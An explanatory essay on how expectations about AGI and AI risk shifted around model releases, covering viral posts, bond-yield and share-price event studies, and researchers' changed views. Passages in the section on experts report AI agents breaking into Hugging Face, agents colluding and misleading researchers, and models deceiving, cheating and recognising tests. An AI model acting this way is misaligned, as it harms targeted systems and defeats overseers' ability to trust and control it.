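The most widely shared AI essay of early 2026 was "Something Big Is Happening", which the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted on X in February. It received tens of millions of views. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when few people understood that a pandemic was coming. He wrote that AI could already do the technical part of his job, and he used METR's time horizons to argue that other professions would soon follow. Gary Marcus objected that METR's chart shows tasks that a model completes only half the time, most of them software tasks.

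METR's chart spreads easily because it reduces several years of progress to a single rising line. The axis is in hours of human work, so it is easy to misread as the length of job that AI can take over. A model that succeeds half the time on an eight-hour software task can't necessarily replace a programmer for a day, and it is even less likely to be able to replace someone in a different field, such as a nurse.

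View counts are weak evidence of how many people such a post persuades, because X counts a view when the post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and can count the same person more than once. Quinnipiac found a rise in expected harm between April 2025 and March 2026, but the rise can't be attributed to one essay because much else happened in that period. Quinnipiac also didn't ask when people expected AGI.

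None of the studies of posts described here measured whether reading them changed when anyone expected AGI. They recorded what people wrote, and someone who writes that AGI is near may have believed it for years. An increase in such posts after a release could mean that people changed their minds, or that the release prompted people who already held that view to express it. Readers may also choose to follow writers who share their expectations. In that case, people who see many posts about imminent AGI would have shorter timelines even if the posts had no effect on them.

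Menon and Zhang's participants barely changed their expectations after reading an expert forecast, which gives some reason to doubt that a single post has much effect. Months of posts from people a reader trusts might have more, because each one could make a short timeline seem a little more normal, as theories of social amplification and availability cascades describe. A post can also matter without persuading many people if one of its readers is a journalist or an official.

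A fairly simple trial could measure how posts on X affect people's beliefs about AI. Researchers would ask several thousand regular users when they expect AGI and how likely they think an AI disaster is. They would then pay everyone to install a browser extension, which would hide posts about AI from a random half of them during the month around a major release. If the two halves gave different answers afterwards, the posts probably had an effect. The half with hidden posts would still hear about the release from newspapers and colleagues, so the trial would measure what social media adds to other news. It would also need a large sample to detect a small effect.

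## Financial markets around model releases

Investors who trade on their expectations about AI lose money if they are wrong, unlike people who only post predictions, and anyone who spots an investor's mistake can profit by trading against it. Market prices are therefore evidence about the beliefs of people with a strong reason to be careful. Prices are also exact and available every trading day, so researchers can check whether they moved when a model came out. However, a price combines many beliefs, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

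### Why AI should affect interest rates

Most of this research starts from a theory about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published the theory online in January 2023 and developed it that year in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

Interest is what borrowers pay savers to wait for their money. Suppose a teacher expects AI to make her ten times richer within ten years. She has little reason to save now, while she is comparatively poor, and might prefer to borrow. If most people think as she does, many want to borrow and few want to lend, so borrowers must offer more interest. If she instead expects AI to kill everyone within ten years, she also has little reason to save, because she would not live to spend the money. Interest rates should rise in this case too.

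Economists summarise this reasoning as

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth. The term ρ is how heavily people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would take the real rate from 3% to 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise ρ, and so the real rate, by about five percentage points.

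At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and his colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Chow and colleagues found that high real rates tended to precede high growth in four countries, but had only a few decades of data. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) acknowledges that other economists have found a weak or even negative relationship. The evidence on extinction is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases show that people invest less in a future they don't expect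 to see, but they don't show what happens to interest rates when everyone shares that expectation.

Uncertainty about AI can lower interest rates, because people who don't know whether it will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution.

### How to measure a reaction

A simple bond is a promise to pay, say, $100 in ten years. If it costs $70 today, the buyer earns 3.63% a year, which is the bond's yield. Yields fall when prices rise, so if more people want the bond and its price rises to $71, the yield falls to 3.48%. Investors measure these small changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this is a fall of 15 basis points. On a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, a fall of 10 basis points raises the price by about 3%.

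An event study of bonds adds up the daily changes in a yield around a model release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds them up from 15 trading days before the release to 15 trading days after it, and measures the total relative to the trend of the whole period. For example, if a yield falls from 4.30% to 4.18% over those six weeks, and the trend alone would have taken it to 4.28%, the cumulative change relative to trend is −10 basis points.

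The count starts before the release because some people know about a model early. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. The count continues after the release because investors need time to work out the model's implications.

### Yields fell when they should have risen

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. US government bond yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after release. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds, which are close to real interest rates, also fell. The declines typically began 10 to 15 trading days before release.

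Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether they were good or bad news about the pace of AI progress. They used a Metaculus question on which more than 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive. Over the six weeks around each release, the median date moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13. To judge whether the changes in yields could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

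| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| AGI forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| AGI forecast moved later (13) | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall more around releases that brought the forecast date forward more, with a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year bonds. This is more direct evidence of a link with the forecast, but over the longer window the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

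These results are puzzling because the theory predicts that news of faster progress will raise yields, whether investors expect abundance or extinction. Andrews said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had thought they might find growth expectations rising, and he called the decline "very, very surprising".

He was talking about an earlier version of the study. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, came out in July 2025. The September 2025 version used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi have since doubled the number of releases, dropped DeepSeek from the main sample, allowed for overlapping windows and added the split by AGI forecast. They are also more cautious about what the falls mean. In 2025 they emphasised that investors might have begun to expect less growth, or to think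 "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (an end to scarcity) less likely. In 2026 they give more weight to explanations in which investors expect more growth.

One reason for caution is that the paper's simplest model requires large changes in belief. If yields fell only because doom or bliss seemed less likely, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of either by 0.098 percentage points. (The September 2025 estimate was 0.208.) Over 30 releases that adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have needed to start with an estimate of at least 2.9%, unless news between releases kept raising it again. A starting estimate that high is hard to reconcile with the 30-year real rate of 1.6% in late 2022.

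The forecast also doesn't separate good news from bad very cleanly. Since median dates slip later as time passes, a release that gave forecasters no new information could count as bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 "faster" releases, but also by 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" ones. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability has since stayed above 95%. Still, the 0.5-point increase may help explain why yields didn't rise around the supposedly disappointing releases.

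### Open models had the opposite effect

The four companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. His sample of 47 models, 23 open and 24 closed, includes releases by Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open one. In Björkegren's regressions, which allow for overlapping windows, the changes for 30-year bonds are somewhat larger: yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The rises are less certain because some of his tests can't distinguish them from chance, but the difference between open and closed releases holds in most of them. When he pooled all the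 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

This is hard to explain if investors were reacting to capability itself. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Björkegren found that the AGI forecast shifted by similar amounts around both. If investors had been revising their own AGI timelines, yields should have moved in the same direction each time. He also found no meaningful difference based on how well a model performed, how close it was to the best available or, among open models, whether a Chinese company had made it.

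Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more kinds of firms to borrow to build their own AI systems, which would raise interest rates. Investors may also expect the gains from open models to go to different people.

### Why the results on surprise differ

The closest thing to a measure of surprise in either study is the change in the forecast date for AGI. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly when the date moved earlier, while Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved it earlier and those that moved it later.

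Most of the disagreement could come from the open models. Suppose that good news about a closed model lowers yields by 15 basis points and good news about an open model raises them by 15. Someone who studied only closed models would find a strong response to good news, while someone who studied equal numbers of both would find none. Björkegren split his whole sample by the AGI forecast, so effects like these could have cancelled out. When he looked at open and closed models separately, yields seemed to fall more around closed releases that brought the forecast date forward. But each group had very few releases, and he calls the estimates extremely imprecise.

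Andrews and Farboodi partly checked this by adding 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around the "faster" releases, but the drop was less statistically significant, as one would expect if open models dilute the effect.

The samples also cover different periods. The latest closed model in Björkegren's sample is GPT-5, from August 2025, while Andrews and Farboodi include five later release dates. With so few releases, a handful can change the result of splitting the sample. Surprise may have moved yields around closed releases, but there is too little evidence to be confident.

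### Other reasons for yields to fall

Investors could expect faster growth and still accept lower yields if they think most people won't share in it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who modeled such an economy. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in this model shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may fear for their wages and save more. In a related account by Ricardo Caballero, AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and because they save a large part of their gains, demand for safe investments rises.

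*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, argues that faster growth makes American government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. Official estimates suggest that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programmes such as pensions and health care. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account. In fifteen-day windows around 17 model releases, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points. By their calculation, investors would have needed to expect only about 0.01 percentage points more annual growth to cause that fall.

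That change is much easier to believe than the ones in Andrews and Farboodi's model. But if AI news made the government a safer borrower, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of that kind. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened, unless AI news made companies safer borrowers too, but it did not widen around the "faster" releases. The explanation also fits poorly with open models, which presumably raise growth as well.

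Finally, the releases may have coincided with other news. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and investors often buy government bonds in a banking crisis. To check, Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis without each possible set of one, two or three release dates. Yields still fell around the remaining "faster" releases, although the fall was not statistically significant for some combinations. The result also held, at least for longer-term bonds, when they controlled for economic news and market volatility, and when they drew their random dates from days with central bank meetings or new inflation figures.

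Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily and the study has much less independent evidence than 30 separate events would provide. The result for "faster" releases was significant over the shorter window but not the longer one in a stricter test that allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another. Coincidence is less likely than for a single release, but still possible.

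### Share prices

Share prices are a worse guide to AI timelines than bond yields, though they get far more attention. A share is a claim on a company's future profits. News of faster AI progress may raise expectations of those profits, but if it also raises interest rates, each future dollar is worth less today, so the share price can rise or fall.

Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 index of large American companies nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved much differently around releases than around random dates. Differences between companies are easier to detect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models, and identified the companies whose share prices tended to rise when AI use grew quickly.

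The shares most exposed to AI use outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days around releases by the leading AI companies. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only marginally significant. Releases by other companies had a weaker effect. The most exposed shares also outperformed by about 0.34% in weeks without a major release, so much of their advantage had built up gradually. Together with the flat S&P 500, these results suggest that releases mostly change which companies investors expect to profit, rather than how much they expect companies to earn in total.

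The best-known market reaction to a single model followed DeepSeek's release of R1, an open model, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, investors sold Nvidia's shares so heavily that the company lost a record $589 billion in market value. Many had assumed that better AI would require ever more of Nvidia's chips. R1's capability surprised them and made them question how much AI companies needed to spend, so they revised their forecasts of Nvidia's sales.

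The delay shows how hard it is to date a surprise. R1 had been public for a week before the fall, and DeepSeek had released a preview of it in November. A researcher who looked only at the release day would have missed the fall, but the 15-day window also includes the effects of models that Google and OpenAI released on 30 and 31 January.

The falls in software companies' share prices after AI product launches in 2026 are similarly ambiguous. If investors think customers will replace their accounting software with an AI agent, they will sell the software company's shares even if they expect the agent to be harmless and good for the economy. A launch may also involve no jump in capability and just make an existing ability easier to buy.

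### Fear, growth and profits in one price

The table shows how several changes in belief should affect prices, if everything else stays the same.

| What investors come to expect | Long-term real yields | AI companies' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster growth that most people share in | Up | Up or down |
| A higher chance of human extinction | Up | Down |
| A higher chance of a disaster that most people survive | Probably down | Unclear |
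| Gains for shareholders and losses for workers | Down | Probably up |
| Higher tax revenue | Down, for government bonds | Little direct effect |
| Higher profits for AI companies at other firms' expense | Little change | Up |

Investors who become more hopeful about AI can move bond yields in the same direction as those who become more afraid. Fear can also move yields either way, because people have a reason to save for an AI disaster they might survive, such as an engineered pandemic, but not for extinction.

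Comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones can help a little in explaining why yields fell around model releases. If the two bonds pay out in the same year, both would be worthless after extinction and equally unimportant in a world without scarcity, so a change in the chance of either outcome should alter both prices in the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones around releases, although the result was only marginally significant. Changed odds of these outcomes therefore can't fully explain the falling yields, and lower expected inflation may be part of the explanation.

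Basic theory predicts that yields rise when investors become more afraid of extinction, so the fall in yields around closed releases is some evidence that these releases did not have that effect. But a realistic increase in fear would move yields too little for these studies to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 four percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, a difference of about 0.17 points a year. If investors held the same views, treated the catastrophe as extinction, and raised their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 30% after a release, yields should rise by less than 2 basis points. The studies struggle to detect changes much smaller than 10 basis points.

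## Professionals who changed their minds, and those who did not

Market prices can show that investors changed their minds, but not why. Many people who work with AI have given their reasons in essays, interviews and open letters. Their accounts are imperfect evidence, because people misremember what they used to think and some have a stake in what the public believes. An account is most useful when the person put their earlier view on record before the event that changed it.

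### Three researchers in 2023

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who has written about minds and machines since the 1970s, has publicly described a change in his views on AI. In June 2022 he wrote in the *Economist* that GPT-3 confidently answered absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. He called its answers "cluelessly clueless". About a year later he told a podcast interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought human-level AI was perhaps centuries away, and now he feared it would soon leave people far behind. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two statements, though he also mentioned earlier shocks, such as computers' victories at chess and Go.

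Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, resigned from Google in spring 2023 to speak about the risks. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but in May 2023 he lowered his estimate to 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. New models impressed him, including a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. He also made a more theoretical argument, that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing the numbers inside them, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking. This argument doesn't depend on any single release, so the models may have prompted Hinton's change of mind without being his main evidence.

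Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had been working on making AI more intelligent and applying it to medicine and climate change. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. He became more worried after ChatGPT's release, and in 2023 he too shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI, to between 5 and 20 years.

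### Old warnings and new ones

By 2026 Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI for three years, and news reports didn't always distinguish a change of mind from a repeated warning. In April 2025 Hinton estimated that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would arrive in 4 to 19 years. PPC Land called this a significant acceleration compared with his estimates two years earlier, and he did say that AI had developed faster than he had thought. But his figure of 5 to 20 years from May 2023 meant 2028 to 2043, while 4 to 19 years from April 2025 meant 2029 to 2044. Compared with that earlier figure, his dates had moved a year later. (He had given longer estimates before May 2023, so the description may refer to one of those.)

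In September 2026 Hinton told members of Congress that they had "maybe a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. He said that AI was now designing better AI, and he called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". When giving dates, he cited other researchers, many of whom now expected superintelligence within a few years. In an interview described in Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, he stressed that the agents had worked together and tried to mislead researchers. He was talking about an accident as well as a capability jump, and he expressed an old fear more urgently. His view changed more clearly on jobs, where Fortune reports that he had come to worry about people losing work to AI.

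Bengio became less worried for a time, even as AI's abilities kept growing. In an interview relayed by HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*, he recalled feeling "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to solve the problem. By early 2026 his confidence in humanity's future had risen "by a big margin". He credited his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI designed to understand the world rather than act in it, with no hidden goals. Perceived risk can therefore fall because a solution looks more likely, even if a person expects powerful AI just as soon.

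Around the same time, Bengio told Transformer, in an article titled *Yoshua Bengio*, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs of models deceiving people, cheating, and recognising when they were being tested. That September, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he described the summer's security incidents as a preview of losing control of AI. Digital Journal's headline, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), was more dramatic, but a Lithuanian report of his remarks, Kauno diena's *Vienas iš dirbtinio intelekto kūrėjų*, includes his comment that people like him had expected this for a long time. If so, the incidents confirmed his forecast and gave him little reason to revise it, however useful they were for persuading others.

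### Inside the laboratories

Some employees of AI companies see results months or years before the public, so their surprise can come much earlier than their warnings. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates his change of outlook to mid-2023, just after his team found that it could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. About a year and a half later, o3, a model of that kind, surprised outsiders with its score on ARC-AGI-1.

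Pachocki published his essay, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's launch. In the main passage, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary of the same title, he strongly expects that AI could keep advancing at its current speed until it drives its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He based this expectation on internal results rather than Astra's public scores. Outsiders can't check those results, but OpenAI published some figures at about the same time. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Pachocki also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Mint's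 *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of rapid progress, cited an accident as the reason he changed his mind. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he called the intrusion the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He might not have said this if the agents had shown the same abilities without a break-in.

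Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two reasons for his change of view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. He had worked on AI risk since 2016, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a January essay in which he already warned of damage to civilisation. His view of what companies should do changed more. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By September he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In a follow-up that November, *We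 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

His title echoed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of companies building advanced AI. Willison (2026) noted that there were 1,324 by 2 August, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs another laboratory.

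The letter shows that concern was common among these employees, but not that a capability jump had caused it. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who expected no emergency for twenty years could agree to that. In its supporting statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said a slowdown might be needed "at some point in the future". The letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that news may have encouraged people to sign. We also don't know what the signatories believed a year earlier.

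When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left the industry in September, he said things could be out of control "by the end of next year", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. He gave up a job over this belief, so he probably meant it. But he could still be wrong, and he may have held the belief for some time before he resigned.

### What the speakers stand to gain

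Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the company's confidential draft filing and notes that Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion by the time he endorsed the essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes reactions ranging from "marketing ploy" to a complaint that pacing doesn't go nearly far enough. Other warnings drew similar criticism. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement, and Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* objected that OpenAI was warning about a race it was helping to lead while presenting itself as the company best placed to manage it.

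Investors could read the same essay as a sign that Anthropic's product is extremely powerful or that governments may soon limit its sale, so the financial motive is less clear than it first appears. A leading company might also want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

Readers can weigh a leader's warning without deciding whether he is sincere, by comparing how likely he would be to give it if he were convinced of the danger and if he weren't. Suppose a reader thinks a chief executive who had become convinced would publish such an essay 80% of the time, and one who hadn't would publish it 40% of the time. The essay should then double her odds that he is convinced. A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up by making it. Amodei's commitment to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic like that of employees is better evidence of his beliefs than the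 essay, provided he keeps it.

People who reassure the public have interests too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" after Astra's release. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so he benefits if customers believe it. LeCun, who says large language models are a dead end, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. Even Bengio has an interest, since Canada and Germany announced 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero on the day AFP published his interview. Hinton, by contrast, gave up a senior job to speak. Rogelberg (2026), *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, reports that he accuses AI companies of focusing mainly on short-term profits.

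### Reasons for staying put

LeCun doubts both the dates and the danger. According to HotNews.ro, he doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. One of his best-known arguments against language models, from 2023, is mathematical. A model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a chance e of going wrong, and errors are independent and can't be undone, the chance that an answer of n pieces is correct is

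(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error in each piece, is 1%, an answer of 100 pieces is correct 37% of the time and one of 500 pieces less than 1% of the time, so long tasks would almost always fail.

Later events count against this argument. The length of software task that models can complete has risen from minutes to hours, partly because the error rate e has fallen and partly because models now notice and repair many of their mistakes, which the formula assumes they can't do. LeCun's other main argument has held up better. He says that a system trained mostly on text lacks the understanding of the physical world that a cat or a small child gets from experience. Success at programming or mathematics hardly tests this, so he can reasonably keep the second argument after giving up the first.

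Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputed the claim that most alarmed Amodei and Pachocki. In a September 2026 essay, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He reasoned that they should be improving if AI were already speeding up AI research, a prediction that later data can test. But the results could be flat for other reasons, such as the tasks measuring skills that matter little for building new models.

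Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expected capable agents early without becoming much more alarmed. In January 2025 he predicted that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level software engineer. In September 2026, when other executives were calling for an industry-wide slowdown, he implied that one wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which an agreed slowdown would have made harder.

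### Whose goalposts moved?

People often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by setting a test for AI and then replacing it with a harder one once a model passes. The accusation is fair only if the sceptics treated the first test as decisive. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is a useful example, because several of the people who argued about it had said beforehand what they would count as AGI.

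Marcus had done so in 2022, when he challenged Musk to bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. He listed five tests and said that an AI would need to pass at least three. They included explaining the characters' motives in a film, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Puzzle games weren't on the list, so Marcus was consistent when he denied in September 2026 that Astra's score proved AGI. He would be moving the goalposts if an AI passed three of the tests and he then asked for another.

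Chollet had also set a standard in advance. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, he said that passing his test wasn't the same as reaching AGI, and that AGI would have arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Designing a fourth test is consistent with this standard. But the standard is very demanding, because test designers can search for whatever AI still does badly, and they may go on finding such tasks long after AI has transformed most work. Someone worried about danger might need a different threshold because, as Pachocki points out, an AI can be very dangerous without exceeding people at everything.

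People who announced that AGI had arrived may also have changed the standard for it, by lowering it. Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI only if it can work largely on its own and do most paid jobs better than people. No score on a set of puzzle games, whether 62.7% or 99.9%, can show that a system meets that definition.

A sceptic can also learn from Astra without calling it an AGI, as Marcus did when he accepted that the advance was real. A sceptic who pointed to scores below 1% in March as evidence that AI couldn't handle new problems has to accept the September score as evidence that it can, because the low scores could only support her view if a high score would have counted against it. She could still argue that the September score should change her view only slightly because companies may have trained their models on similar games, but that argument is more convincing if she made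 it before the score came out.

### Go players

DeepMind's AlphaGo gave professional Go players one of the most sudden shocks any profession has had from AI. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best players. AlphaGo defeated the European champion in October 2015. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, studied the games from that match and predicted that he would beat the program 5–0 or 4–1. In March 2016 he lost 4–1. His judgement of the October games may well have been sound, but AlphaGo had improved a great deal in the five months between the matches.

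Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, saw another expert surprised by AlphaGo but still expected to beat it himself. He wrote during the match that it might beat Lee but couldn't beat him. He lost to it 3–0 the following year.

Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he could not defeat. In a 2024 interview with the *New York Times*, he said he could no longer enjoy the game. He had lost something that had given his work meaning, and he was concerned that people no longer admired creativity as they once had. A catastrophe was not his main fear. Other professionals kept playing and learned from the machines. In a 2023 study of 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, Shin and colleagues found that the quality of play had changed little for decades and then rose markedly after AlphaGo, as players tried more new moves. The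 study shows what players did after the shock but not how they felt, and its later data leave out players who had quit.

### Mathematicians

When Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of its hardest problems and said they would probably resist AI for at least several years. Epoch later added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and in September 2026 it declared even that set saturated.

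Some mathematicians had changed their minds well before then. In March 2025 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to a human expert's. He offered odds of 3 to 1, implying that he gave AI at most a 25% chance. In early 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose, which implies a chance above 50%. Ken Ono, a number theorist, was shaken in May 2025 when he watched an OpenAI model solve what he considered a good doctoral-level problem in about ten minutes. He later joined a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

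Both men revised their views of what AI could do and when, and neither change was mainly about danger. They had also tried the models on problems they understood well, so they probably learned little from the official end of Tier 4. Mathematicians who hadn't been following AI had another shock in September, when OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A mathematician who became alarmed that month could have been reacting to the end of Tier 4 or to OpenAI's claim. OpenAI's claim would be the better reason, because research requires people to find new results and check them, while FrontierMath problems have known answers.

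### Programmers and the limits of self-report

Programmers have used AI at work more than almost any other profession, but their trust in it appears to have fallen. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them every year. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% to 33%, while the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. The share who didn't see AI as a threat to their jobs fell only from 68% to 64%. The respondents are volunteers and differ from year to year, but the results suggest that programmers noticed more errors as they used the tools more, even though the models were improving.

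Many accounts of sudden change date from the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that October that AI agents didn't yet work well and that AGI was about a decade away. In January 2026 he reported that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand, with some autocomplete, to leaving about 80% to agents. He called it the biggest change to how he worked in two decades of programming. He changed his mind about one use of AI, but not necessarily about when AGI will arrive.

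Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. They estimated that AI made them 50% more productive. Some also feared losing their skills or eventually having no role. They work for a company that sells AI, but the more serious problem with their estimate is that people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used a code editor running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

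| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% interval is about 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they perceived. Using the tools had barely corrected their forecast.

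METR began a larger study later that year, with more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that AI now appeared to save the returning developers 18% of their time (95% interval from 38% saved to 9% lost) and newly recruited ones 4% (15% saved to 9% lost). METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some did not submit the tasks where they expected it to help most.

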